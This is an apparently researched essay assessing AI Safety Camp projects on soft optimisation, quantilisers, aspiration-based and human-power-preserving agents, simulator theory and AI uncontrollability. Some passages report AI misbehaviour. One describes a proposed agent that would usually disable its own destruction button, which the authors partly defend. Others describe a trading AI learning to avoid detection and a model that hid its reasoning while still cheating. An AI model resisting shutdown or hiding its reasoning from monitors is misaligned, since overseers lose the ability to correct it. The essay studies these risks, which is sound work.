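The team received money to continue almost immediately. *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang, Habryka and colleagues, 2023) records a $125,000 grant to the three members in May 2022 to investigate the origins of modularity in neural networks. The fund supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future. The grant was about forty times the size of the one the camp lists for pessimistic agents.

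In January 2023, the fund gave Bushnaq another $72,560 so that two people could spend six months looking for "formalisms for modularity in neural networks". This suggests that defining modularity was still a problem a year after the camp began. By then the fund had committed nearly $200,000 to this research.

The later research was closer to existing AI systems. The fifth post in *Selection Theorems* was about basin broadness, which is how far a trained network's parameters can change before its performance gets much worse. Bushnaq later studied interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside AI models, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

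In a comment under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, the organisers' January 2024 appeal for funds, Bushnaq wrote that the project was "basically still continuing at Apollo now". In a note that AI Safety Camp later quoted, he said more cautiously that Apollo's interpretability agenda had "some relationship" with ideas he had developed at the camp. He had donated €5,000 to the camp and was defending it when he made the stronger claim. Still, he was describing his own research, and even the cautious version means that some ideas he developed at AISC6 remained useful well after the camp ended.

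He also credits AISC6 with bringing him into the field. That may turn out to be the more important result, but other researchers can use the failed replication and the objections to Q regardless of what became of the team.

### How did mentor-set problems work out?

AISC6 had many established mentors, and Bushnaq thought no earlier edition had as many. The participants Steiner interviewed, all from earlier editions, said most mentors didn't put in many hours. The teams made the decisions, while mentors gave occasional advice and helped with the final report.

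Having mentors choose the problems was meant to serve the mentors better and perhaps help teams avoid poor topics. The early results were mixed. In his May 2022 comment, Ellen said about three mentors were a little negative about the experience and three others were somewhat to very positive. Half or more of the teams ended up exploring angles their mentors had not planned for. He also thought about two participants would probably continue working with a mentor after the camp.

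One organiser made these rough counts before the edition had finished, and they don't separate theoretical teams from the rest. They show that choosing the problem gave mentors limited control over what a team did, but they are too small to show whether the arrangement worked.

It can be a good sign when a theoretical team changes its plan. The modularity team began with one hypothesis, failed to reproduce the main evidence for it, and widened the project to other explanations. It would have learned less by sticking to the original plan. Wentworth seems to have made the change easier, since the team thanked him for much useful advice. A mentor who appeared only at the beginning and end could not have helped much with those decisions.

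Ellen planned to make AISC7 even more like a research lab. About six past participants and reviewers with some experience facilitating research would each invite independent researchers to explore a neglected area together, in person, for roughly two months. He suspected that group conceptual research might work better with spontaneous conversations and flip charts.

The edition's main recorded output is a collection of essays in which Forrest Landry argues that no one can keep artificial general intelligence safe in the long term. *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11* lists $170,000 in follow-on funding for that project, more than the modularity team's first grant.

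## What did mathematical projects achieve under project leads?

The mathematical projects from AISC8 onward led to a planning algorithm with a proof, an encouraging test of an old safety idea, and help with papers already under way. Most built on research their leads had begun before the camp.

| Edition | Project lead | Subject | What existed at the end or soon after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISC8 | Jeremy Gillen | Foundations of soft optimisation | Report on LessWrong |
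| AISC9 | Jobst Heitzig | Agents with aspirations | Paper and code |
| Probably AISC9 | Alex Altair | Agent structure problem | Attempt at a formal statement |
| AISC10 | Benjamin Kolb | Practical quantilisation | Experiments in two settings |
| AISC10 | Abram Demski | Trust between successive agents | Coauthored paper, recorded lectures |
| AISC10 | Matthias G. Mayer | Factored space models | Further theoretical work |
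| AISC10 | Johannes C. Mayer | Algorithms of intelligence | Theoretical work on learning patterns |
| AISC11 | Jobst Heitzig | Agents that protect human power | Revised paper, with no stated link to the camp |

### Soft optimisation at AISC8

Gillen came to AISC8 with a possible solution, which he had published two months earlier in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023). He wrote it at MATS with John Wentworth as his mentor. He suggested that an AI should estimate how reliable its measure of success is, and optimise less hard when the measure is less reliable. For example, a quantiliser could do this by sampling from a larger top fraction of actions.

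His team planned to look for better versions of the quantiliser. According to AI Safety Camp, Benjamin Kolb, Simon Fischer, Juan Azcarreta Ortiz, Danilo Naiff and Cecilia Wood joined him, and they ended up spending most of their time on the philosophy of agents and on small examples of Goodhart's law. They started from the intuition that an agent should optimise softly because it is uncertain about its goal, but came to doubt that uncertainty alone was a good enough reason.

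In *AISC team report*, Fischer, Kolb and colleagues (2023) began with the observation that the highest scores tend to contain large positive errors. An agent can correct for this by using Bayes' rule to calculate the expected true value given each score.

For example, suppose that true values and errors both follow the same bell curve, centred on zero. An action that scores 4 then has an expected true value of 2, because on average half of its score is error. The agent should still choose the action with the highest score, but halving that score gives it an estimate that is right on average.

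With other distributions, the highest score can be a bad choice. In one of the team's examples, some actions had much more reliable scores than others, and the agent couldn't tell which. A very high score was then almost certainly unreliable, so it was weak evidence of the action's value. The agent did better by choosing an action with a modest score. When the team varied the shapes of the distributions, the expected true value kept rising with the score unless extreme errors were both common and more common than extreme true values. This seemed to agree with a theorem other researchers had already proved.

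In all these cases, an agent with exactly the right beliefs about its errors doesn't need soft optimisation. It can maximise expected value and do as well as its information allows. But designers can't give it exactly the right beliefs, and they have the least data about the unusual actions that strong optimisation tends to select. If the agent's beliefs are wrong, the expected value it calculates is just another flawed score, and Goodhart's law applies again. Giving the agent beliefs about how wrong its beliefs might be doesn't solve the problem, because those beliefs can also be wrong.

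The case for soft optimisation therefore depends on the agent being wrong about its own uncertainty. This is a real clarification, though much of the argument came from an earlier post by Abram Demski. The team also admitted that it remained confused about what the right starting beliefs would contain. One reader replied that they might not need to be exactly right. With sufficiently cautious beliefs, a designer might be able to prove a limit on the damage, and researchers in reinforcement learning had already done some work in this direction. (Reinforcement learning trains an AI by rewarding it for good results.)

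The team also explored a few side questions, including one about stochastic gradient descent, a standard way of training neural networks in small, partly random steps. If the steps stay the same size, training hovers around the best solution instead of settling on it, so Fischer and colleagues described the method as a soft optimiser already in wide use. That is true in a sense, but the randomness has no particular connection to where a score is unreliable, which is where an AI should be careful.

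The report also included a new formulation of the quantiliser. The team had not finished testing soft optimisation in practice.

### Quantilisation and Kolb's tests at AISC10

Kolb returned as a project lead at AISC10 to run such tests. In his proposal, *Scalable Soft Optimization*, he credited the AISC8 project as his inspiration. By then he was writing a master's thesis on the family of training methods he wanted to adapt.

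A quantiliser needs a reference policy, which gives the probability of each action before any optimisation. It also needs a score for each action and a fraction q. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the reference probability, and samples from those in proportion to their reference probabilities.

Suppose there are 1,000 actions, all equally likely under the reference policy, and q is one tenth. The quantiliser chooses at random among the 100 actions with the highest scores. Each of these now has a probability of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, and the other 900 have none. No action has become more than ten times as likely, so as long as harm can't be negative,

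expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the reference policy = 10 × the reference level

If five of the 1,000 actions would be disastrous, the reference policy picks one of them 0.5 per cent of the time. In the worst case, errors in the score place all five in the top 100, and the quantiliser picks one of them 5 per cent of the time. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action could cause a disaster every time.

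The designer doesn't need to know which actions are disastrous or how the score goes wrong, but the guarantee is only useful if the reference policy rarely causes disasters. If that policy caused a disaster a fifth of the time, a limit of ten times that rate would be over 100% and so rule nothing out. *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introduction on the EA Forum, mentions that one way to get a suitable policy is to train an AI to propose actions that it predicts humans would take. Such a quantiliser would lose some capability, since it would ignore good ideas that no human would have.

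The guarantee also weakens if the agent quantilises each step separately. A factor of ten at each of two steps can make a harmful sequence 100 times as likely. Kolb's proposal avoided this by quantilising whole sequences of actions.

#### The difference from KL regularisation

Developers of language models already use a kind of soft optimisation. They reward the model for high-scoring answers and penalise it for moving away from a reference model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With a penalty of strength λ, the best policy is

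probability of an action ∝ reference probability × e^(score/λ)

This formula puts no fixed limit on how much more likely an action can become. If 999 of the 1,000 equally likely actions in the earlier example score 1 and a disastrous one scores 20 by mistake, the KL-regularised agent with λ = 1 chooses the disastrous action more than 99.99 per cent of the time. The quantiliser chooses it 1 per cent of the time, and would do the same if its score were 20 million, because it uses only the ranking of the actions. With a stronger penalty of λ = 10, the KL-regularised agent chooses the disastrous action less than 1 per cent of the time. But to set the penalty properly, the designer needs some idea of how large the errors in the score might be.

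#### What the team built and found

Ranking 1,000 actions is easy, but an AI that plays a game or writes a paragraph has too many possible sequences to list. Kolb proposed setting a threshold instead and sampling from the reference policy on the condition that the total reward exceeds it. Existing training methods can't easily handle a sharp threshold, so he planned to use a smooth version, which in effect caps the reward. An agent then gains almost nothing by going far above the threshold, where a faulty reward is most likely to mislead it.

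Chance makes this harder. Suppose an agent can buy a lottery ticket. Many of the sequences with a very high reward are ones in which it bought a ticket and won, so an agent that copies the actions in those sequences will buy tickets. Kolb knew about this problem and planned to start from an algorithm that partly corrects for it.

He worked with Alim Gumran, Ammar Shaikh, Abhay Dayal Mathur and Jonathan Bostock. To compare the methods, they needed tasks with a faulty reward for training, a separate measure of true success and a sensible reference policy. They had trouble finding such tasks and settled on one traditional multi-step task and one involving a language model. AI Safety Camp reported that the team's variant of quantilisation outperformed KL-regularised training on both.

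This is encouraging because theorists had praised quantilisation much more than it had been tested. However, two tasks can't show how often the advantage would appear, especially since the team struggled to find tasks that suited the comparison. The practical variants only approximate quantilisation, so its guarantee doesn't necessarily apply to them.

### Heitzig's agents with aspirations at AISC9

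A quantiliser still treats a higher score as better. Jobst Heitzig's AISC9 project dropped that assumption and gave the agent an *aspiration*, a set of acceptable results. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) works out the mathematics. Heitzig was one of its four authors, and Simon Fischer had been on Gillen's team the year before.

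One of their examples is an agent that should buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. It keeps track of the apples, the oranges and the cost without combining them into one score. It has no reason to look for an eleventh piece or to go to extremes to get the fruit for free.

The agent plans in three steps:

1. It works out which average results it could achieve from each situation.
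2. It chooses a random mixture of actions whose average result meets the aspiration.
3. After acting, it adopts a new aspiration for the situation it has reached, chosen so that the overall average stays acceptable.

Suppose the agent wants an average result of 6, and one action gives 4 while another gives 10. It can take the second action a third of the time and the first the rest of the time, since 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 10 = 6.

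Now suppose a coin toss will put the agent either in a poor situation, where it can achieve anything from 0 to 4, or in a good one, where it can achieve 6 to 10. To average 6, it could aim for 3 in the first and 9 in the second, or for 4 and 8. The agent often has this kind of freedom, and a designer can use it to make the agent safer.

Dima and colleagues proved that their algorithm meets any achievable aspiration, provided that the agent's model of the world is correct and contains finitely many situations, none of which the agent can return to. Most of the calculation scales well to larger problems. One part is the search for a suitable set of policies to plan with. They could not prove how long this search would take, but numerical experiments suggested that it was manageable.

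The guarantee covers only the average result. In the first example, the agent never gets 6, only 4 or 10. This is a serious weakness for a safety method, because an agent could meet its aspiration on average by mixing disastrous results with very good ones. The paper suggested using the agent's remaining freedom to prefer less variable results, or actions similar to those of a trusted default policy. It also suggested avoiding positions from which the agent could make the world very unpredictable if it malfunctioned. It advised against pursuing any of these aims too hard, since that would bring back the problem the method was meant to avoid.

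The paper appeared in August 2024, four months after AISC9 ended. The authors thanked AI Safety Camp, the fellowship SPAR and Heitzig's wider project, SatisfIA, so the camp probably deserves some of the credit, but not all of it. LessWrong's index of camp posts includes an informal introduction to the same designs, which three of the paper's authors, Heitzig, Fischer and Simon Dima, helped write. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Heitzig supplied the concept and the software, and the other three authors worked on the formal analysis.

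### Heitzig's agents that protect human power

Unlike his AISC9 agent, the one Heitzig proposed for AISC11 always wants more of something, namely long-term human power.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) presented a first version of the design in August 2025, before the team met in January 2026. A revised version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), followed about four months after AISC11. This later paper does not mention the camp, so it is good evidence about the idea but not about what the AISC11 team contributed.

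#### How the agent measures power

For each goal that a person might have, the agent estimates the person's capability, which is roughly the chance of achieving the goal, with a discount for delay. The parameter values that Heitzig and Potham favour give

individual power = log₂ (sum of capability² over all possible goals)

| What the person can achieve | Sum of squares | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Any of eight goals, for certain | 8 | 3 bits |
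| Either of two goals, for certain | 2 | 1 bit |
| Any of four goals, with a 50% chance | 1 | 0 bits |

Squaring the capabilities rewards reliability, so two certain options count for more than four coin tosses.

The agent then combines the power of different people, giving most weight to whoever has least. At one natural setting, two people with 2 bits each have a combined score of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, the score falls to about −0.09, even though the total is the same. At this setting, if two people have 1 bit each, no gain for one can make up for the other losing everything. Further formulas combine power over time and allow for uncertainty.

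Many of these formulas were design choices in the 2025 version, but in the revised version Heitzig and Potham proved that most of them follow from a list of requirements. For example, the logarithm follows partly from the requirement that a person's power in two unrelated parts of life should add up. The proofs don't show that the requirements are right, but a critic can use them to see which requirement to reject.

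#### How the agent would behave

The authors analysed several simple situations. In one, a person gives the agent an order but makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time. If the agent obeys immediately, the person's capability is about 0.89. If it asks for confirmation once, this rises to about 0.96. Asking a second time would lower it slightly, because the added delay and chances for error would outweigh the benefit. An agent that cares only about this person's present power would therefore ask once and then obey. The authors also expect the agent to avoid offering people more options than they can handle, and to make commitments that help them plan.

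The shutdown result is more worrying. The agent would usually let people pause it, but it would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. Heitzig and Potham argue that this may not be undesirable, because the agent would disable the button only when doing so increased human power by their measure. But people would most want to destroy the agent if that measure, or the agent's model of the world, were badly wrong.

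Soft maximisation is meant to guard against such errors by having the agent sometimes choose actions other than the one that seems best. An action that promises one more bit of power than the alternative is twice as likely to be chosen at one setting, and eight times as likely at a stricter one. But KL regularisation produces the same exponential rule when the reference policy gives every action the same probability, so an agent that overestimates one action by enough will choose it nearly every time. A quantiliser would be better protected against this, though it would need a trustworthy reference policy.

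Heitzig and Potham listed other possible problems, such as the agent manipulating what people believe about one another, and called for independent researchers to attack the whole approach. They left methods for large, realistic environments to a later paper.

### The agent structure problem

A theorem about agent structure would help people predict how an AI will act in untested situations. If everything that behaves like an agent contains goals and beliefs, researchers can look for them. The claim needs some restriction, because a giant table listing the right action for every possible history could behave exactly like an agent without containing anything like a goal.

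Such a table would be enormous. If an agent can make ten different observations at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible histories after 20 steps. The claim is therefore more promising for systems much smaller than the table they would otherwise need. A theorem would have to define good performance across many environments, set a limit on size and define what counts as having the structure of an agent. The last is probably the hardest, since the definition must exclude the table without also excluding agents with an unfamiliar design.

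Alex Altair tried to state the claim formally in a post but did not settle whether it is true. The post probably came from AISC9, based on its date and on LessWrong's index, which lists the post under AI Safety Camp without naming an edition.

### Three agent-foundations projects at AISC10

#### Understanding Trust

Abram Demski's project on tiling agents was called Understanding Trust. A known obstacle shows why trust needs mathematical study. Suppose an agent will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor will act well. The successor also acts on proofs, so the agent must prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same formal system, the agent has to prove that system reliable from within it. Theorems by Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb rule this out for any consistent system that can handle basic arithmetic. The agent could trust a successor that used a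 weaker system, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. Tiling researchers look for other conditions under which trust is justified.

Newcomers can't easily contribute to Demski's research agenda in their first week, so he gave a talk on it almost every week and also met each of the four team members individually. If each session lasted an hour, this would have taken about half of the ten hours a week that the camp now asks of leads, not counting preparation. He recorded the talks and planned to put them on YouTube.

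The four members, Norman Hsia, Roman Malov, Hanna Gabor and Paul Rapoport, also helped Demski revise a paper about his approach, and Hsia and Rapoport became coauthors. When AI Safety Camp published the results in September 2025, Demski was still meeting regularly with Hsia and Malov.

The project gave four people three months of close contact with an experienced theorist, and two of them continued for several more months. The camp's summary doesn't mention a new theorem, but someone who wants to work in a small field with few textbooks may find this contact more useful than a modest result of their own. The format depends on a lead who has a substantial body of ideas to teach and is willing to give up a good deal of research time.

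#### Factored space models

Matthias G. Mayer's project began with a theorem. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) had presented the framework in December, a month before AISC10 started. Mayer co-wrote the paper with Magdalena Wache, who had worked on pessimistic agents at AISC5, and others.

The framework is meant to help with a problem in working out what causes what. When two variables are statistically independent, meaning that one gives no information about the other, researchers often conclude that there is no causal connection between them, but the independence can be a coincidence.

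Suppose a light comes on only when two tossed coins land differently. Whether the light is on is then the XOR, or "exclusive or", of the coins. The first coin helps determine whether the light comes on, but if both coins are fair, knowing how the first one landed gives no information about the light. The second coin is equally likely to match or differ, so the chance that the light is on is 50 per cent either way.

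Now suppose that both coins land heads 90 per cent of the time.

| First coin | Chance the light is on, fair coins | Chance the light is on, biased coins |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 50% | 10% |
| Tails | 50% | 90% |

With biased coins, the first coin gives a lot of information about the light. The two were independent in the fair case because of the particular probabilities, not because of how the system works.

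A factored space model describes the system as a set of basic factors, here the two coins, and every other variable as a function of those factors. The first coin depends only on factor 1, while the light depends on factors 1 and 2. In a simple case like this, two variables are *structurally independent* if they share no factors. The two coins are structurally independent, but the first coin and the light are not.

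Garrabrant and colleagues proved that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent under every set of probabilities in which the factors are independent. In the example, one could test whether the first coin and the light are structurally independent by trying every possible bias for each coin. If the first coin and the light are statistically dependent under any combination of biases, they are not structurally independent.

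Causal graphs, the usual tool, have an arrow from each cause to its effect. They work well when researchers already know which variables matter, but they have trouble when some variables are completely determined by others, as the light is by the coins. The new framework handles these cases, which could make it useful for studying AI systems, where a high-level description such as "the model expects rain" should be completely determined by the numbers inside the model.

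Factored spaces also give a notion of time. The light depends on everything the first coin depends on and more, so the coin comes before the light. With fair coins, though, the data alone isn't enough to infer this order. Any two of the three variables are independent and determine the third, so the light and the first coin could equally well be the basic factors.

AI Safety Camp said Mayer's team made progress on the theory that might help in designing interpretable AI. That description is much less specific than the theorem, which the authors had proved before the team existed.

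#### Understand Intelligence

Johannes C. Mayer began with the most ambitious aim of the three leads, to design the algorithms of intelligence by hand. His proposal narrowed this to a first question about how an AI could find useful structure in its surroundings. In AI Safety Camp's project list, he gave the examples of an AI recognizing that many sequences of small movements amount to "grab object", a useful action to plan with, or that many different scenes contain a "tree".

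He, Gustaf Graf and Negar Arj narrowed the question again. According to AI Safety Camp, by the end they were studying how to model simple computable environments efficiently and learn the patterns in them. Open-ended toy worlds are a sensible place to start because researchers can know every rule and check whether an algorithm has found the right patterns. The camp reported "conceptual and theoretical progress", but its summary describes no specific algorithm or theorem.

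### Which results needed more time or an existing agenda?

Soft optimisation is the clearest case of a project that needed more than one edition. Kolb spent AISC8 on the theory and returned almost two years later to test it. The first project gave him a reason to think that soft optimisation was worth testing and enough interest in the subject to lead a team, but the method he tested, quantilisation, was older than both projects. The modularity team from AISC6 also needed far longer than one edition.

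Heitzig's aspiration paper took much less time, though he had a wider research project and another fellowship to draw on. His work on human power began well before AISC11 and continued after it. At AISC10, Demski and Matthias Mayer both had years of earlier research to build on, some of it by other people.

Gillen also had an agenda, but his team set most of it aside to ask whether its main assumption was right. That was probably a good use of three months. A small group could also make progress on this question by discussing examples, while a new theorem about tiling might have required several months of study first.

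It is hard to tell from these projects how a team would do if its lead arrived with only a question, because people who propose mathematical projects have usually thought about the problem beforehand, and the camp's application process favors those who have. In each project with a documented theorem or paper, at least one person already knew which definitions to start from.

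## What did conceptual projects achieve under project leads?

Conceptual teams at AISC10 produced essays, talks and design experiments, and one team had a useful debate with its readers. Three of the projects produced something quite different from what their leads had planned. Results from AISC11 are harder to find.

| Project | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator Theory | One post on LessWrong | Six posts and a talk |
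| Hashiness model | A mathematical proof and at least one draft paper | A conference poster, a talk and a follow-up workshop |
| Wise AI Advisors | A way to train AI advisors by imitation | A case for studying wise AI more generally, with suggested next steps |

The lead of a conceptual project can't promise a particular result, because the team may find that the original question was the wrong one. For the same reason, an outsider can't learn much about whether the team made progress by comparing the plan with the result.

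### Simulator Theory

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting text. *Simulators vs Agents*, a series of six posts by an AISC10 team, describes the view that these models imitate patterns in human writing. Those patterns include characters with goals, but on this view the model itself needn't have any. The view differs both from that of technology companies, which often present the models as tools, and from many arguments about AI risk, which treat them as agents with goals of their own.

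The pseudonymous writer Janus had popularised simulator theory in a 2022 essay, and Kralisch had worked on it too. AI Safety Camp advertised Will Petillo's project as one to write a single post summarising the theory and its implications for AI risk. His team also tried to define the three views more carefully.

In *Agents, Tools, and Simulators*, the team distinguished them by asking what most concisely describes each kind of system:

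- for an agent, the outcomes it brings about
- for a tool, what it allows its user to do
- for a simulator, the patterns of whatever it models

In the team's terms, a neural network that learns chess by copying grandmasters simulates an agent, while one that learns by trying to win is an agent. Both will usually play to win. But in a position where a grandmaster would probably blunder, the imitator will tend to blunder too, while the other network will look for the best move.

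A language model starts out like the imitator. Companies then train it further by rewarding good answers, and the team thought this made it more like an agent that uses a simulator.

Outcomes alone don't fully describe human behaviour, so under their definition of an agent, the team had to call humans an impure example. This is awkward because in *Lenses, Metaphors, and Meaning*, the last post of the series, Petillo, Herrington and colleagues (2025) wanted a good metaphor to cover the case that first gave rise to the word. The team had already acknowledged that humans are such a case for "agent".

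#### What the three views imply about risk

*Aligning Agents, Tools, and Simulators* argues for a version of Goodhart's law, in which a powerful agent that pursues some human values will sacrifice all the others. People care about more things than anyone can define, so the agent will be missing some of their values. On this argument, the agent will destroy everything people care about, because their values depend on one another and losing some ruins the rest.

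This is too strong as a general rule. An agent has a reason to sacrifice a value only if that value competes with its goals for a resource such as land or money. But a sufficiently ambitious agent would run into many such conflicts, so a weaker version of the worry still holds.

With tools, the danger comes from users who are malicious or make mistakes. Even with good tools, people still have an incentive to build agents, because a tool needs someone to operate it.

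The team was more hopeful about simulators because of the order in which they learn. A typical reinforcement learner starts with a fixed goal and then learns about the world to achieve it. A language model first learns a broad, approximate picture of what people value, and any character it plays forms its goals with that picture already in place. Such a character might be less likely to pursue one narrow aim at the expense of everything else.

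The team used a stock-trading AI to show how the predictions differ. An agent might trade on inside information whenever that was the easiest way to make money. Its developers could penalise lawbreaking only when they detected it, so they would also be rewarding the AI for avoiding detection. A simulated trader would behave more like a reasonably decent person, mostly refusing to cheat but sometimes giving in if the company pushed too hard for profits.

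This suggests an experiment in which researchers vary how closely they monitor the AI and how much pressure they put on it, to see which affects cheating more. The result might be hard to interpret, because people also cheat more when nobody is watching, and a good simulation of a person would do the same.

A reader raised a more basic objection, that humans aren't aligned with one another. They understand human values fairly well but have their own interests, and so would an AI that simulated them. The team agreed, replying that it had meant safety from one kind of danger, the unlimited pursuit of alien goals. It admitted that its use of "alignment" had drifted towards understanding and absorbing human values. This leaves the hopeful argument much narrower, because a simulated human might not turn the world into paperclips but could still lie or seek power.

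#### Could the theory be wrong?

The team also applied the agent and simulator views to four recent experiments. In one, researchers trained a model on insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. The team counted this as strong evidence for the simulator view, since insecure code suggests a certain kind of author and the model might play that kind of author everywhere. In another, researchers penalised a model for thinking about cheating on programming tasks, and it kept cheating but hid its reasoning. The team counted this as strong evidence for the agent view. The other two experiments provided weak evidence, one for each view.

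The team had picked the experiments informally and knew the results before applying the theory. The team concluded that language models have a mixture of agent-like and simulator-like properties. That is plausible, but almost any result would fit a mixture unless the theory also predicts which properties will dominate and when.

Petillo and colleagues recognised this danger and compared it to the way astronomers once added circles within circles to preserve the idea that the planets moved around the Earth. They argued that a legitimate change to a theory makes new, testable predictions, while a bad one only explains evidence after the fact.

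They also separated a theory's "big" predictions, which matter but are hard to check, from "small" ones that matter little but are easy to check. If the small ones come true, the big ones become more believable. The team offered three big predictions:

- Language models are less likely to pursue strange goals to extremes than the agent view suggests.
- Misuse and poor steering may be even more serious problems than people had imagined.
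- Both points could change if companies adopt training methods that produce more agent-like systems.

For small predictions, the post said only that more research was needed. The nearest thing to one in the series was the team's suggestion that the earlier layers of a neural network might run the simulation while the later layers act as an agent that draws on it. Researchers could look for this, but one team member mentioned only a quick, loose check of a related idea about how training changes the layers.

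### The hashiness model

At AISC10, Ellen tried to prove that artificial general intelligence is uncontrollable, drawing on the reasoning of Forrest Landry. Landry supervised the project, and Sandberg was its research lead. Landry had set out his argument in computer programs and specialised language that other researchers couldn't easily check, and critics have found his writing hard to follow. In *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, the project's leaders proposed putting the argument into standard mathematics.

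The name comes from hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that a tiny change to it produces a completely different output. Sandberg described a toy model in which one mathematical function stands for the AI and another for the system that tries to control it. Each function has a level of complexity and a level of "hashiness", or how much it mixes information. The question is when the controller can keep the AI's output within desired limits.

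A much simpler example shows why mixing matters. Suppose a controller can choose an AI's input and wants a safe output. If each part of the output depends on one part of the input, the controller can correct a bad part by changing the matching input. If the AI behaves like a perfect hash function, the controller can only guess, and

average number of guesses = 1 / share of outputs that are safe

If safety requires 40 binary digits to have the right values, about one output in a trillion is safe, so the controller needs about a trillion guesses. But if half of all outputs are safe, the controller needs two guesses on average, however hashy the function is.

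An argument for uncontainability therefore has to show, in addition to hashiness, that safe outcomes are rare and that designers can't choose a less hashy AI. Mathematics can show how the difficulty of control grows in the model, but whether a real AI resembles the model is a separate question. The proposal acknowledged this by promising to explain how the premises correspond to the physical world.

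By the end, the team had become more cautious. AI Safety Camp called the team's work a "first, exploratory step" towards identifying which features of a system matter for control. The team asked whether the resources needed for control grow steadily, grow exponentially or jump at some threshold, and whether there was any theoretical basis for controlling agents. The camp's list of outputs included a poster at a conference on AI control but no paper or theorem.

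Sandberg had specified the kind of mathematical objects to study, but the link between those objects and real AI was still an analogy. Although the team did not produce the promised proof, its final questions were a better starting point for research than the original plan, because either answer was possible.

The project was also hard for outsiders to assess at the start. Its leaders said that explaining the model to Sandberg had taken eight hours of conversation. They asked applicants not to look for flaws until they understood the model, and admitted they couldn't offer good evidence beforehand that learning it would be worth the time. Asking critics to understand an argument first is reasonable, but a newcomer who has spent weeks learning a model may become reluctant to reject it.

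According to AI Safety Camp, the work on uncontrollability received $305,000 in grants. The grants show that at least one funder thought the question was worth pursuing, but they don't show that any funder accepted the answer.

### Wise AI Advisors

Chris Leong's AISC10 project started from the argument that capabilities could improve very quickly if AI helps to build better AI. Unless people's wisdom improves as well, they may gain powers that they don't know how to use safely. Leong and his team members, Matt Hampton, Chris Cooper and Richard Kroon, looked at whether AI could supply some of the missing wisdom by giving good advice.

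AI Safety Camp reported that the team explored why the field needed research on AI wisdom and proposed next steps. Leong was excited about his team members' work, but the first gain he listed for himself was that he had shifted his focus from imitation to wise AI advisors in general.

That change could save a researcher a lot of time. An AI trained to imitate wise people might learn to sound like them without learning their judgement. If Leong had built a whole research programme around imitation, this problem alone could have made it fail. With the broader question, he can drop a method that fails and try another. But a broad question has no obvious finishing point, and it is easy to keep broadening it instead of answering it.

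He drew on his experience in movement building when he decided to build up a research field. A researcher working alone could have made the same decision, but a project lead practices explaining the subject every week to people who might work on it.

In his comment on AI Safety Camp's funding page, Leong said that leading the project might have helped him get a place on the ERA Fellowship in technical governance, as well as conference meetings with Will MacAskill and Max Dalton, two prominent figures in effective altruism. He acknowledged that he had no way to know how much difference it had made.

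Leong's change of mind is harder to evaluate than a published result would be. Still, if the original direction was poor, it was much better to learn this after three months than after three years. Whether his new direction is better will depend on what he and others do with it.

### Autostructures

The Autostructures team questioned whether research should aim for fixed definitions. Sahil Kulshrestha and Murray Buchanan led the project at AISC10 with two facilitators and 12 other participants, a far larger team than usual.

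One team argued that some ideas in AI safety, such as deception and power, mean different things in different situations, so a definition that works in one setting may miss the danger in another. Researchers could share their informal understanding instead of a fixed mathematical model, and have AI turn it into a formal model suited to each situation.

According to AI Safety Camp, participants first designed interfaces based on this idea, then applied it to causal loop diagrams, which use arrows to show how things influence one another. For example, a diagram might show investment increasing AI capabilities and better capabilities attracting more investment.

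The second phase had four sub-projects:

- extracting formal structures from sources such as conversations
- combining formal models from different fields
- modifying a model in ways that depend on its context
- sharing models through a wiki that adapts its explanations to each reader

The difference from ordinary software is clearest in the modification project. A program can reverse every arrow in a diagram without using any information about what the arrows mean, but it needs information about the subject to show a researcher how the diagram would change for a country with no AI companies.

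The camp mainly listed presentations as results, with some further links from the extraction and composition teams. These can show that a design is possible, but a useful test would compare researchers who use the tools with others who don't, for instance to see whether people from different fields misunderstand one another less often.

A fixed definition may be too crude, but everyone can see and criticise it. If AI instead gives each researcher a different formal version of "power", two people could think they agree while using different concepts. The team would need a way to show which parts had changed between versions.

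The project continued at AISC11 under Kuil Schoneveld, who had participated the year before. Groundless Alignment described it as designing for a period when AI is very cheap and fast but "still only moderately intelligent". If that period is short, the tools may need to change almost as soon as people learn to use them.

### Two arguments about risk at AISC11

A general search finds no collection of AISC11 results like the camp's collection for AISC10, although individual teams may have published separately. Outsiders can still learn what to look for from the plans for two of AISC11's conceptual projects.

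Sean Herrington was on the simulator team before he led the AISC11 project on the assumptions behind AI doom. The topics are related, since Petillo and colleagues argued that people with different unstated pictures of AI can easily talk past one another.

Herrington aimed to find a minimal set of assumptions. The shortest possible set is the single assumption "AI will cause human extinction", which is enough to reach the conclusion but explains nothing. A useful set would contain weaker assumptions that people could judge separately. There might also be several such sets, because one route to extinction could require an AI with its own goals while another requires only people who misuse AI.

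The project is easier to check than most conceptual projects. Its set of assumptions is incomplete if someone can consistently accept all of them and reject the conclusion, and it isn't minimal if the conclusion still follows without one of them.

Matt Farr used the term "substrate-flexible risk" for the danger that AI will move to designs people can't interpret. Tools for inspecting an AI often depend on how it works internally, so a detector that reads certain signals in one model may be useless on a model that stores information differently.

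Developers would still have to adopt the new design. They could refuse to use anything they couldn't inspect, though they would be under pressure to accept a design that performed much better. Farr's argument depends partly on how AI companies behave, so a formal model of the AI alone wouldn't settle it.

The project started from an existing position paper, and the Tokyo AI Safety Conference had accepted an earlier version in 2025. AI Safety Camp relayed Farr's report that the researcher Leonard Bereska said he hadn't thought of the risk. That is some evidence that the idea was new, although Farr mentioned it while recruiting. The AISC11 team's contribution would be whatever it added to the paper, such as a precise version of the argument or an experiment that could count against it.

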